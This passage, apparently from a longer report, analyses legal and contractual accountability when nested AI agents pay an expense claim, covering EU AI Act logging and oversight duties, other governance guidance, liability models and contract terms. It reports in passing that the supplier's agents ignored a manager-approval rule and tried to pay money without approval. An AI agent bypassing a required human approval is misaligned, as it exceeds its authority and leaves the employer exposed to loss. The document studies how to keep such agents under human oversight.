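The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses does not include paying travel expenses, but it does include monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. The system could therefore become high-risk if the employer used the fraud verdicts to judge its employees' honesty. If the supplier had not offered the system for that purpose, the employer would also legally become its provider, with the duties of a company that puts a high-risk system on the market.

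Otherwise the supplier, which sells the expense system under its own name, would probably be the provider, and the employer would be the deployer, the organisation that uses it. If the system did count as high-risk, these duties would matter most to an investigator:

| Duty under the AI Act | Who has it | In the reimbursement |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it logs events automatically (Article 12) | Provider | The supplier's agents must produce logs |
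| Keep the logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, each for logs under its control | The employer keeps the assistant's logs and the supplier keeps its own |
| Allow effective human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | The supplier must build in a way to intervene and stop |
| Assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority (Article 26) | Deployer | The employer must give the manager training, time and the power to refuse |
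| Agree in writing on information and technical access (Article 25) | Provider and the companies that supply parts of the system | The supplier needs such an agreement with the fraud-check vendor |

The words "under its control" leave a gap for nested agents, because the employer can keep every log it has for six months and still have nothing from levels 1 to 3. The Act also has no specific rule for deciding whether nine connected agents are one AI system or several, although this affects who counts as a provider. Six months is the minimum, so Claude Code's default of keeping transcripts for only 30 days would be too short if the supplier relied on them as its logs.

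These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Who has to repay the €1,900 depends on the contracts and on national law, not on the AI Act.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks before deployment, keep humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and enable users to act responsibly. It also recommends allocating responsibilities between the companies involved, which is more relevant to the reimbursement than the AI Act's general definitions. The companies still have to write that allocation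 into their own contracts.

In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invited comments until April. The paper proposes a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents, including how to link an agent's actions to a person in the records. A concept paper creates no duties, and an auditor can't certify the supplier against it.

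### Should the top answer for the whole tree?

One view is that the organisation at the top should be responsible for everything below it. The employee dealt only with her employer's assistant, and did not choose the finance supplier or know about the fraud-check vendor. If a fault anywhere in the tree left her without her money, she shouldn't have to find out which of nine agents caused it. The employer chose the supplier and can replace it. Holding the employer responsible also gives it a reason to ask how many agents are involved before it signs a contract.

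The opposing view is that each organisation should answer only for its own level, since it can't supervise what it can't see. The employer did everything right by passing on the rule, and only the supplier's developers could have fixed the expense agent. If the employer pays for the supplier's mistakes, the supplier has less reason to prevent them. Small companies might also avoid using other companies' agents if they had to answer for every level.

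The second view is weak because it depends on finding the level where the error began. Trained annotators agree on the responsible role in only two-thirds of cases, and outside parties often have only the outputs, so a company can usually argue that the error began somewhere else. Some losses may have no single origin. Reid and colleagues point out that failures can emerge when agents interact in ways that no single organisation's controls cover. If every organisation answers only for its own errors, the person harmed by such a failure bears the whole loss.

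A chain of contracts can combine the two views. Each organisation answers to its direct customer for everything below it, and recovers the loss from its own supplier if the fault lay further down. The employer answers to the employee, the supplier to the employer, and the vendor to the supplier, so nobody needs a contract with a company two levels away. If no one can explain a loss, the contracts can make the organisation with missing records pay, which gives every level a reason to keep records.

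Suppose the €940 hotel bill in claim 4720 turns out to be forged, and the manager would have refused it. The supplier must repay the employer €940 because its agents ignored the approval rule. The supplier could ask the vendor for a contribution only if the vendor had wrongly cleared the bill, but the vendor reported it as uncertain, so the supplier bears the loss. If all twelve receipts are genuine and the manager would have approved them, the employer has lost no money, but it still has to report and fix the failed control.

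The chain breaks if one company can't pay or has limited its liability too far. At €4 per claim and 50 claims a month, a limit of one year's fees would be €2,400. That covers one forged bill of €940, but not the same loss on three claims, which would total €2,820. The employer should compare the limit with what the agents could pay out before someone notices the fault, rather than with the price of the service.

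### Contract terms for the operator

Before connecting its assistant, the employer needs the supplier to agree to four terms, because the employer will have little influence over the records once there is a dispute.

| Term | What it should require | What it would provide for claim 4720 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of sub-agents | A list of all agents and companies below the supplier, with their tasks and maximum depth; notice before any change | The names of the expense and payment agents, and the fact that the vendor had no part in the payment |
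| Retention | Task messages, reports, tool calls and versions of models and instructions, kept for as long as the employer may have to audit a claim; no deletion during a dispute | The message "Approval will follow if needed", even a year later |
| Access to records | Inputs as well as outputs, within a fixed number of days and in a readable format | The comparison of what each agent received and sent |
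| Notice of incidents | A report within, say, 24 hours of discovering a payment outside the rules, with the affected claims and the steps taken | A chance to ask the bank to return the money before the monthly accounts |

The supplier may object to the access term because task messages can reveal how its product works. The companies can agree to have an independent examiner read the confidential parts and tell both of them only where the rule changed.

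The notice term should cover near misses too. If the bank refuses an order for €1,900, the employer loses no money, but the refusal shows that an agent tried to pay without approval. The term should also say who informs the employee and who may restart the agents.

Each term has to bind the next company down as well. The supplier can't hand over the vendor's records unless its own contract with the vendor gives it access and requires the vendor to keep them for at least as long. To find gaps while no money is in dispute, the employer can pick an ordinary claim once a quarter and ask for the full record from all levels. There is a gap if the vendor's part is missing or arrives after the agreed deadline.
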